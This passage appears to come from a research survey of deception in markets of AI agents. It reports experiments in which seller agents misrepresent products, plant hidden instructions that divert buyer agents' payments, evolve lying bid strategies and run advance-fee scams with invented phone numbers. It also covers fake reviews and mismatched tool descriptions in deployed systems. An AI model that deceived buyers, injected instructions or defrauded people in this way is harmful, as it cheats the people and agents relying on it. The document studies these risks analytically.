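In *Agent Bazaar*, the deceiver lied about the product. A seller can also try to sway a buyer agent with claims about the seller's own standing. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulation built at Microsoft, where buyer agents order from restaurants or hire building contractors. A buyer agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

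In the manipulation tests, a business added one of the following to its description: false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about rivals, or hidden instructions to the buyer agent. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the business received. The table combines the paper's results with those in Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a blog post about the same experiments.

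| Buyer model | False credentials and invented popularity | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | Diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Clear increase in payments | Diverted all payments |
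| Qwen3-4B | Clear increase in payments | Diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed purchases to judge | Too few completed purchases to judge |

A caption in the blog post describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the paper calls both resistant. The chart above that caption includes GPT-4o but not GPT-4.1, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

Hidden instructions had the strongest effect, but they exploit a weakness in the software and aren't claims about quality. False credentials and invented popularity, which are closer to ordinary misrepresentation, worked mainly on the smaller models. This suggests that a better buyer agent can resist crude exaggeration.

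Even so, counting payments can hide smaller effects. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured influence in money. They showed agents two equally good products at the same price, added a sentence about one of them, such as a claim of popularity or an expert's recommendation, and raised its price until agents chose it only half the time. With each of six kinds of added text, agents chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

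Buecheler and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o and other models that were old by late 2026, and they measured a claim's influence whether or not it was true. Still, their results show how a seller could profit from a claim without taking the whole market, by charging slightly more than an equally good rival while keeping its customers.

### Buyers that took the first offer

Buyer agents in Magentic Marketplace also strongly favoured the first offer they received. When three businesses made offers, buyers accepted the first between 60% and 100% of the time. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B always took it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 87% and GPT-OSS-20B 80%. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60%, in the contractor market.

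Allowing for rounding, these percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 15 choices. A sample that small is enough to show a strong preference but not to rank the models.

Taking the first offer does the buyer no harm when all offers are equally good, but customers did worse when searches returned more businesses of varying quality. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers.

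A buyer that takes the first acceptable offer can reward bad sellers even if nobody lies. A seller that runs a small, cheap model and checks nothing can usually reply sooner than a careful one, so the buyer may accept its offer without comparing the two.

### Stronger buyers and indistinguishable descriptions

More capable buyer agents might resist false descriptions better. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram.

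Ten tools competed on each platform, and each had a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's description before every new round. The researchers planted no dishonest sellers. They told each agent only that its objective was to get its tool selected more often, and didn't mention honesty. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used only the descriptions to choose a tool for each of 360 questions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer.

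With four of the five seller models, buyers' success rates often ended higher than they started, and never fell by more than seven percentage points. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers claimed data that their tools did not return and copied the wording of popular rivals. Buyers' success with the Amazon tools fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. With the Instagram tools, it fell from 77% to 40%.

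Capable buyers couldn't prevent this because the descriptions had become too similar to tell apart. They chose the first tool in the list 61% to 79% of the time, although the order was random. The best Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 11%. This result is close to the pooling outcome in economic theory.

In a shorter test on Amazon, adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned kept the exaggeration mild. A similar instruction did little in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and a seller's owner may prefer to leave such an instruction out. Tang and colleagues gave buyers no way to learn from bad choices, because each question started a new session with no ratings or memory. Buyers also had to pick a tool for each question.

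### Whether honest trade stopped, shrank or continued

Honest trade did not stop in any of the three simulations with planted dishonest agents.

| Simulation | Honest trade under attack | How buyers could respond |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Bazaar* | Shrank: bids for honest sellers' cars fell by nearly half between three and nine fake accounts | Pass, or use ratings and past purchases |
| Ng and Shen's mediated market | Continued against simple saboteurs, but fell by 28.5% in rounds 51–100 when saboteurs spread suspicion | Avoid known cheats, or use the mediator |
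| Magentic Marketplace | Buyers kept buying, but vulnerable models sent money to manipulative sellers | Compare offers, with no chance to learn from earlier purchases |

The *Agent Bazaar* figure is estimated from the deceiver's share of revenue and includes the effect of having fewer honest sellers. The number of honest sellers fell by more than the bids for them did, so each remaining one attracted more bids than before. An honest seller that stays in such a market may therefore do well even as the whole market shrinks.

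The Magentic Marketplace simulation included no repeated dealings, so buyers had no chance to become distrustful, and its steady trade is not evidence that trust would last. In the other two simulations, buyers found out soon after a deal what they had received, so they could avoid some of the dishonest sellers and keep trading with honest ones.

None of the three simulations tested a credence service, such as the contract summary, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after purchase. They also did not test saboteurs that both spread suspicion and replace their accounts.

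## Whether deceptive strategies spread through a population

Karten and colleagues fixed the number of fake accounts in each run of their used-car market, and Ng and Shen added saboteurs on a schedule. The share of cheats in those markets therefore couldn't change with how profitable cheating was. With real agents, the share could change. If a seller that exaggerates wins more contracts, other owners may make their own sellers exaggerate too, and exaggeration may become normal practice.

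### Ways a strategy can spread

An agent can rewrite its own instructions after losing a contract, or it can copy a competitor. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, simulated users imitate the model choice and general attitude of more successful users when their own assistants do badly. Owners can shut down agents that lose money and launch variations on profitable ones. Developers can retrain a model on whichever sales pitches customers preferred. Replacement and retraining can spread deception even if nobody chooses to deceive, because the owner may look only at the sales figures.

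Copying spreads profitable strategies only if agents copy more successful competitors. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), language-model agents copied a neighbour's position in a search task 77% to 86% of the time, compared with 54% for people, but the agents that copied more earned little extra. If sellers copy this indiscriminately, a deceptive strategy could spread or fail to spread regardless of whether it is profitable.

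### The replicator equation

The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. If a share x of sellers deceive, and deceivers earn D while honest sellers earn H, the deceivers' share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(D − H).

With more than two strategies, the share xᵢ of strategy i changes at the rate xᵢ × (strategy i's earnings − average earnings). Because only relative earnings matter, deceivers spread even in a market where everyone is getting poorer, as long as honest sellers are doing worse.

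A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a small group using any other strategy earns less. Let E(S, T) be what strategy S earns against strategy T. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) > E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) > E(T, T). To show that deception is stable, a researcher must therefore show that a few honest agents would earn less in a population of deceivers, not just that one agent gained by lying.

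In the TruthMarketTwin marketplace with warrants, for example, an honest sale earns 4 and a false one earns 6 − 8p on average, where p is the share of false sales that buyers catch. Whether deception spreads depends on how p changes as more sellers deceive.

| Chance of catching a false sale | Deceivers earn when rare | Deceivers earn when nearly universal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 5.2 | 5.2 | Deceivers take over |
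| Half the deceivers' share | 6 | 2 | Deceivers settle at 50% |
| Half the honest sellers' share | 2 | 6 | Deceivers die out if they start below 50% and take over if they start above |

Buyers who check more as fraud becomes more common would produce roughly the middle row. At a 20% share, deceivers earn 5.2 and spread, while at 80% they earn 2.8 and decline. At 50%, buyers catch a quarter of the false sales and both kinds of seller earn 4. Neither honesty nor deception is evolutionarily stable here, because a rare user of either does better than the majority. The bottom row could describe a market in which honest sellers report deceivers. Both strategies are then stable, and which one prevails depends on the market's history.

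A general loss of trust slows the spread of deception only if it reduces deceivers' earnings more than honest sellers' earnings. In the contract market, a bad seller earns 5 more than a good one when both receive the same price. If buyers become suspicious and offer less, both sellers lose the same amount, so the gap stays at 5.

### Bidders that revised their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested what happens when agents rewrite their instructions after competing for work. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two bidders seek the same contract. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for no more than $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise to meet both the deadline and the budget.

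GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner based on what the bidders said. Another GPT-4o agent compared the bidders' statements with their private profiles and counted the false statements. After a session, the bidder learned the result, reflected on its strategy and revised its instructions once. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Bids won, before and after revision | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
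|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

All six models won more often and lied in more of their turns after a single revision, but the paper's other results make it doubtful that the additional lying won the contracts. When Ying and colleagues gave the unrevised GPT-5 explicit permission to deceive, it made false claims in 78% of its turns, the same rate as after it revised itself without permission. It won 8% of its bids with permission and 48% after the revision, so something else in the new instructions must have helped. They may have led the bidder to address each of the client's requirements, which the client was prompted to look for.

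The win rates are also hard to interpret because, for these runs, Ying and colleagues don't name the model behind the rival bidder, which did not revise its instructions. The client had to choose one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, as they do in the experiments where bidders debated over several turns. The "before" figures match those from a different format, in which each bidder made a single proposal. In that format, GPT-5 won 6% of bids in one seat and 4% in the other, and no model won more than 10% in either seat without permission to deceive. The paper does not explain who won the rest.

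If the rival was an equally capable agent, a 48% win rate means that GPT-5 went from nearly always losing to roughly matching its rival, not that deception made it dominant. The figures for deceptive turns and deceptive sessions are also inconsistent. A session with one proposal has one turn, so the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, but Ying and colleagues report 94% and 64%, respectively, for GPT-5 before revision.

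### Why the experiment doesn't establish stability

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but they did not simulate a population. When two identical deceivers bid against each other, each wins half the time on average. Deception would be stable if a rare honest bidder won fewer than half of its contests against them. The experiment didn't test this because it didn't put honest bidders among revised ones. It also stopped after one revision, so it can't show whether agents would keep lying, lie more or return to honesty over many rounds.

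Agents were already deceptive before they revised their instructions. Without permission to deceive, they made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. Revision raised this to between 90% and 98%.

The setting also removed the usual reasons to be honest. The client judged bidders only on what they said, and nobody delivered a website, missed a deadline or received a bad review, so the chance of being caught was zero. Lying also spreads in the example above when there is no chance of being caught. The experiment is therefore most relevant to credence services and to first contracts between strangers, where a buyer has little to go on except the seller's description.

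Ying and colleagues also compared agents encouraged to win by deception with agents told to win honestly. Across ten test scenarios, the agents encouraged to deceive did not always do better. Gemini won every contract under honest guidance, while Kimi won 90% under deceptive guidance.

However, the agents guided towards honesty still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five separate false claims per session, compared with fewer than four after revision without guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this count as a sign of the rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

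Deceptive strategies transferred better to new scenarios. Using strategies developed in a single scenario under deceptive guidance, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine of the others, while Qwen won in six (67%) using its honestly guided strategy. Better transfer makes sense because an agent can promise to meet any deadline, while an honest case depends on strengths that differ from job to job. But Qwen's gap is three scenarios out of nine, and the honestly guided agents were also dishonest, though less so.

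The experiment gives stronger evidence of intent. In private reflections after revision without guidance, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of cases and Qwen in 60%. When asked to review their own statements, the agents identified every one the auditor had marked as deceptive. Most of the false claims therefore appear to be misrepresentation rather than error, although the agents in this part of the study had permission to deceive.

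### Keeping the agents that make money

An owner can select agents by profit without asking how they earn it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) isolated this process in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their instructions, worked on one difficult arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

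In a market where each wrong answer cost an agent 500, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid 1 for each token they wrote. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. By the end, some instructions contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of this market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

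Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. Rewriting by itself therefore tended, if anything, to make the agents' work more careful, and the charge for tokens overcame that tendency.

The agents knew nothing about the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't have planned to cheat, and their wrong answers were errors rather than misrepresentation. But buyers still ended up with a population that confidently delivered bad work, because the market rewarded cheap answers and never penalised wrong ones. A company that retires its least profitable agents could unintentionally create the same problem.

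The fine in the accurate market also depended on someone noticing every mistake. An agent that was right 37% of the time lost about 215 per round and went bankrupt within about five rounds. If buyers noticed only one mistake in five, an agent that was always wrong would pay an average of 100 per round in fines, the same amount it earned, so bankruptcy would remove few bad agents. Buyers of contract summaries may well notice fewer than one mistake in five.

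The same rule for choosing survivors can have different effects on different models. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of a group survived each generation and passed advice to newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no control without selection, so part of the difference may come from how each model tends to write new strategies.

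### Retraining on what customers preferred

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the two pitches in each pair, and El and Zou trained the models on the winning pitches.

Misrepresentation increased from a low level. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen (from about 9 to 15 pitches in a test set of 1,024) and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama. When the training also taught the models to predict customers' comments, the rates were 1.27% for Qwen and 2.60% for Llama.

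These additional false claims probably didn't drive sales. Misrepresentation increased more in Qwen than in Llama, but Qwen's trained version won almost exactly half its contests against the original. Llama's misrepresentation rate barely changed, yet its trained version won about 56%. Lying seems to have been a side effect of the training rather than the main behavior it rewarded.

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with Ying and colleagues' bidders, which lied in most sessions. El and Zou's sellers could describe a real product truthfully and still sell it. The bidders' true profiles failed to meet at least one of the client's requirements, so to be honest they usually had to admit a serious shortcoming. Deception may be more likely to spread where customers demand more than sellers can deliver.

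Buyers can learn as well. In *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach destinations in a simplified New York City while 100 "Red" agents used conversation to steer them past advertising billboards. The Blue agents didn't know which agents were Red. After each of ten generations, the researchers retrained both groups on the results.

Neither group gained a lasting advantage. At the start, 76.0% of Blue agents passed a billboard. The rate rose to 82.0% in the third generation, dropped to 70.7% in the eighth and was back at 76.0% in the tenth. With only 150 Blue agents per generation, chance could explain much of this variation. Blue agents rejected more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions to visit a billboard, yet most still passed one. Some may have done so by accident, since the measure counted every visit, whether or not a Red agent had suggested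 it.

The Red agents stayed Red in every generation, so this experiment shows whether deception becomes more effective with practice, not whether more agents adopt it.

### Which types survive when payoffs come from real games

Two studies measured how much each type of language-model agent earned in games against every other type, then used replicator dynamics to calculate which types would become more common. This is a more direct test of stability than Ying and colleagues ran. But the agents never switch types, and the calculation assumes that types that earn more will spread.

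In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had agents submit programs that played on their behalf and could read their opponents' code. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, but a third were told to maximise their score cooperatively, a third could deceive, and a third simply maximised their score.

In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. The score-maximisers took over from every starting mix, and both the cooperative and the deceptive agents disappeared. Deception died out because openly taking the other player's coins scored higher than pretending not to, not because honesty was rewarded.

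In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows. Which type took over depended on the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well because simple strategies that reciprocate cooperation are effective and easy to program.

Open code should make deception harder, but it did not eliminate it. One deceptive agent planned to disguise a program that predicted its opponent's next move by using function names that suggested a simple, harmless rule. Agents selling services keep their code hidden, so a result that depends on open code may not apply to them.

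In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) used agents that could message each other but not read each other's code. The agents all ran on Gemma 3 12B and had neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. Pairs played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and 10% of actions flipped at random, so an apparent betrayal could be an accident. Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

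The table gives each type's average payoff per round when messages were allowed. The last column averages the other three, giving what each type would earn if the population began in equal thirds.

| Type | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent | In an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 | 1.91 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.97 |

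Average earnings in the equal mix are 1.82, so deceivers begin to decline at once. Benevolent agents could also invade a population of deceivers, because a lone benevolent agent there earns 1.68 while the deceivers earn 1.45 from one another. Deceivers could not invade a benevolent population, where a lone deceiver earns 1.63 and the others earn 1.90. On these figures, benevolence is an evolutionarily stable strategy and deception is not.

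The margins between benevolent and neutral agents were small. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues resampled their games to allow for chance, the benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples. Deceivers died out when agents could communicate, but without messages a deceptive population was stable in 26% of samples and a neutral one in 86%. Communication thus helped honest agents more than deceivers in this game, because it let honest agents explain accidental betrayals and resume cooperating.

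The surviving agents were honest but not especially cooperative. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only a third of rounds, and pairs of them earned 1.90 per round. Full cooperation would have yielded about 2.9 even with the random errors.

The result reversed in a game with a shared resource. Four agents each chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stops apples growing. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.13 per round when the agents could send messages and 3.76 when they could not. The other agents earned 1.38 each with messages and 2.14 without. The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, and the other agents did more of the cleaning.

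A lone benevolent agent among three deceivers earned 0.79, compared with 3.32 for each deceiver. These payoffs suggest that deceivers could invade an honest population and then resist invasion by honest agents, though Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't apply replicator dynamics to this game.

The two games differ in how honest agents can respond to a cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can stop cooperating with that partner alone, but in the shared-resource game, they can't stop the cheat from harvesting without letting the apples run out for everyone. Agent markets have features of both. A buyer can stop dealing with a seller it knows has cheated, but all sellers share buyers' general trust in agent cards, which honest sellers maintain and dishonest ones reduce.

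### Cycles of deception and checking

A population may never reach a stable mix of strategies. In *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026) modelled 900 simple software agents, not language models, that tend to imitate others with higher payoffs. Deceivers exploit truth-tellers, who never check what others say. Investigators are also honest, but they give up some of their payoff to check.

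In the main setting, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller and loses 0.15 to an investigator. An investigator that meets a truth-teller loses 0.25 relative to it, because it paid to check an honest statement. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third. When deceivers are common, investigators do well and replace them. Once deceivers are rare, checking wastes money, so truth-tellers replace the investigators and deceivers return. A period of little deception in a market could therefore be temporary.

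Adding agents that always told the truth increased deception. When each agent interacted with four neighbours on a grid and 13% of agents were permanently honest, about 85% of the rest became deceivers, because they could keep exploiting agents that never changed strategy. Adding permanent investigators had the opposite effect. When they made up 29% of the agents on the grid, about 66% of the rest became truth-tellers. When every agent interacted with every other agent and 20% were permanent investigators, about 80% of the rest became truth-tellers.

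Song and colleagues also report that a penalty for exposed deceivers didn't end the cycles. But in the setting they used, their formula makes a deceiver lose less to an investigator as the penalty rises, from 0.15 with no penalty to 0.03 at the highest level shown. The result therefore provides little evidence about real penalties, such as forfeited deposits.

The payoffs in this model measure advantage over others. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Sarkadi and Lewis, which found that deception is evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not when they care solely about their own payoffs. Competing for a single contract is close to the first case, because one bidder's gain is the other's loss. Sellers have less reason to deceive in a market with enough work for every competent seller.

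### When deception is likely to spread

Whether deception spreads depends on how detection changes as the number of deceivers grows. In the contract market, a trusted seller with future business to protect gains nothing by cheating once buyers catch more than about one bad summary in eleven. If buyers catch fewer than that no matter how many sellers cheat, replicator dynamics predicts that cheating will take over. If buyers check more as cheating becomes common, cheating should stop spreading when they catch about one bad summary in eleven. Some cheating would then persist, because buyers have little reason to keep checking a market that seems honest.

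Detection also has to leave the deceiver worse off. Honest agents kept deceivers out when they could stop cooperating with a particular partner. But after an identity reset, the same owner returns with the same strategy, so the share of deceivers doesn't fall.

Deception is most likely to spread in one-off contests for work that buyers can't judge, especially if owners keep whichever agents win. It is less likely to spread when buyers deal with the same sellers repeatedly, can grade their work, or can leave a bad seller. Independent checking also helps, but someone has to keep paying for it even when fraud is rare.

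None of these studies combines all the relevant elements. A stronger test would have sellers deliver work that buyers later grade, let owners copy or replace sellers according to profit, and start from several mixes of honest and deceptive agents. It would also vary how often buyers discover bad work, because the predicted outcome depends more on that rate than on how persuasive the sellers are.

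## What has been observed in agent systems in use

Records of agent systems in use usually show only what sellers published and what somebody paid. A false statement in these records may come from an agent that had reason to know it was false, from a person using agents to commit fraud, or from a developer's mistake. Security researchers also report many weaknesses that would let someone cheat, often without knowing of anyone who has used them.

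### What payment and identity standards record about a seller

The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025, lets software pay for a single web request. An agent asks for a paid resource, such as a page of data, and the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain. The blockchain shows which address paid which, how much and when, but not whether the server sent the data or who controls either address.

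ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for agents' identities and reviews. Its developers proposed it in August 2025, and it went live on 29 January 2026. Each agent gets a token that points to a profile written by the agent's owner. The owner can transfer the token, and the agent's reviews stay attached to it. Another registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that it was still largely empty.

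According to Gatta and colleagues, ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, comes closer to recording quality. The buyer puts the fee in escrow, the seller submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the seller or refund the buyer. The evaluator must still be able to judge the work, which is difficult for a credence service such as the contract summary.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) mainly documents the buyer's side. It uses three signed "mandates", covering what the user wanted, what is in the cart and the payment, to help show that a user authorised a purchase.

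| Standard | What it records about a seller | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Payment address, amounts and times | Owner, delivery and quality |
| ERC-8004 | Self-written profile and reviews | Whether the reviewers bought anything |
| ERC-8183 | Whether an evaluator released the fee | Whether the evaluator judged correctly |
| AP2 | The purchase that the user authorised | Whether the service is as good as described |

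In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar argues that businesses still lack a reliable way to confirm who is behind an agent. Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards and so has an interest in how this problem is solved. Verifying who owns an agent would make it harder to escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity.

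### Payments that mostly went to linked accounts

Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, the x402 payment protocol carried 136.7 million payments on Base, one of the two blockchains where it is most used. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced where the money came from and where it went next.

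| Destination of the payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| The payer's own account, or a closed loop of linked accounts | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Another account in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| An account with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three accounts paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Self-payment is cheap because facilitators pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. It can also raise a service's place in public rankings, which order services by the number of payments they complete. A buyer agent that treats this number as a sign of popularity could easily be misled.

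Ling and colleagues make no claim about anyone's intent. The middle row of the table could include companies that hold accounts for many customers and move money among those accounts for ordinary reasons. The last row isn't proof of real demand, because only $187,861 of its $12.8 million demonstrably reached a service in x402's main public catalogue. The rest may include payments to private services that the catalogue doesn't list.

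The catalogue is much smaller than it looks, because its 25,163 offers on Base lead to only 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. Two addresses account for 77% of the offers but had earned only about $2,234 between them. When Ling and colleagues sent one request to each of the 910 websites behind the offers, 474 responded with a request for payment. The researchers didn't pay, so the test can't show what a buyer would have received.

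### Registered agents and their reviews

By 13 May 2026, owners had registered 173,473 agents under ERC-8004 on three blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all of them, along with about 155,000 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid profile that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
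| Where scores cluster | 100, with a smaller group near 0 | 70 to 80 | 100 and near 0 |
| Reviews without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row implies that roughly 12,000 agents advertise a service in a valid profile. Fewer may have a working service, because the researchers checked only the profiles. Many profiles are also copies. The 50 most common descriptions cover 77% of the 98,702 agents with a usable one. A buyer agent couldn't tell most of these agents apart from their descriptions, though the cause seems to be mass registration rather than dishonest sellers imitating good ones.

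An average score means little in this system because reviewers can record almost any number. Some give a rating out of 5 or 100, others enter 1 for "yes", and hundreds on Base entered an agent's revenue in dollars. Most reviewers on Base also seem never to have been customers, since only 6.2% had ever sent a USDC payment of the kind x402 uses.

The share of coordinated reviewers is less certain than it appears in the table. Reviewers were flagged if their accounts got their first money from the same source, but Ling and colleagues point out that a company managing wallets for its customers would produce the same pattern. The flagged reviewers also didn't consistently promote sellers. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged reviews may be automated filler.

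Little money depended on these scores. On Base, the median agent whose payments the researchers could identify had received 70 cents. They didn't study whether a manipulated score ever changed a purchase.

### Tools whose code does not match their description

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, checked tools' descriptions against their code on 2,214 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. About 11% of the 19,200 tools had no description. Among the other 17,030, an automated checker found 1,907 whose description didn't match the code, and 35% of servers had at least one such tool.

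The checker prompts a language model to judge whether the description and code agree, then prompts it with the opposite question, and uses a third prompt to settle any conflict. On 400 real tools that people had also checked, it caught 192 of 197 mismatches and wrongly flagged 8 of the 203 consistent tools. Consistent tools are far more common in the full collection, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags there. If the error rates were the same, about 600 of the 1,907 flagged tools would be false alarms, and the true mismatch rate would be close to 8% of tools with descriptions instead of 11%.

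Overclaiming was the most common problem, at 35% of the mismatches. One tool was advertised as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Another was advertised as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates.

The weather tool's description is probably a copying mistake. The exchange tool's description could be a lie, a plan that its developer never carried out, or outdated. Shi and colleagues don't establish intent in such cases, so their results show that false descriptions are common but not how many are misrepresentation. Servers with at least three mismatches made up 8% of the total but accounted for 60% of the cases. Either careless or dishonest developers could produce this pattern.

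Reading a tool's code also reveals little about how well the tool works. A tool that sends a contract to a cheap model and returns the result matches the description "summarises contracts", even if half its summaries are wrong.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that people set up and instruct. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs analysed 228,684 posts that about 39,500 accounts published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model classified 18.3% of the posts as harmful. It labelled most of these "manipulative", a category that covers flattery and appeals to fear, but human reviewers often disagreed with the model about this label.

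The 3,378 posts (1.5%) that 10a Labs classed as malicious are more relevant. They included scams, advice to install untrusted software and attempts to steal passwords. They often appeared in ordinary discussions about how agents work, where another agent might take them for useful advice. 10a Labs counted the posts but did not measure how many agents acted on them.

It is also unclear who wrote the posts. People can post through agents' accounts, and two spam campaigns produced thousands of posts in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. A few people with scripts could therefore account for much of what looks like widespread misconduct by agents.

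Agents' profiles were a poor guide to what they did. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample of 1.3 million Moltbook posts up to 9 March and found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This doesn't show that the agents lied about their interests, and Moltbook isn't a market, but a buyer agent choosing partners there would have learned little from their profiles.

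### Fraud that people could hand to agents

Online fraud takes labour because somebody has to talk to each victim. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026), of the security company F-Secure, tested whether language models would do this work. Squire told ten models to play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The instructions did not contain the word "scam". The same model also played the buyer, with one of four levels of caution.

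The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), but results varied widely between models. Out of 120 conversations each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got paid in 104, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro in 90, Claude Opus 5.5 in 25, and Grok 4.7 in none because it always refused.

The three more trusting buyers paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller played its assigned role. The most cautious buyer, which asked for proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid in only 21%. Some models persuaded it to pay by inventing an identity. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, and the buyer paid every time. All the invented numbers were in a range reserved for fiction, and the test's rules prevented the buyer from calling them.

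The invented phone numbers are clear misrepresentation, since the instructions supplied none. The promise to deliver is harder to classify. In 133 conversations, the seller recognised a possible scam and still took the money. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that "I do intend to deliver", although it could not deliver anything.

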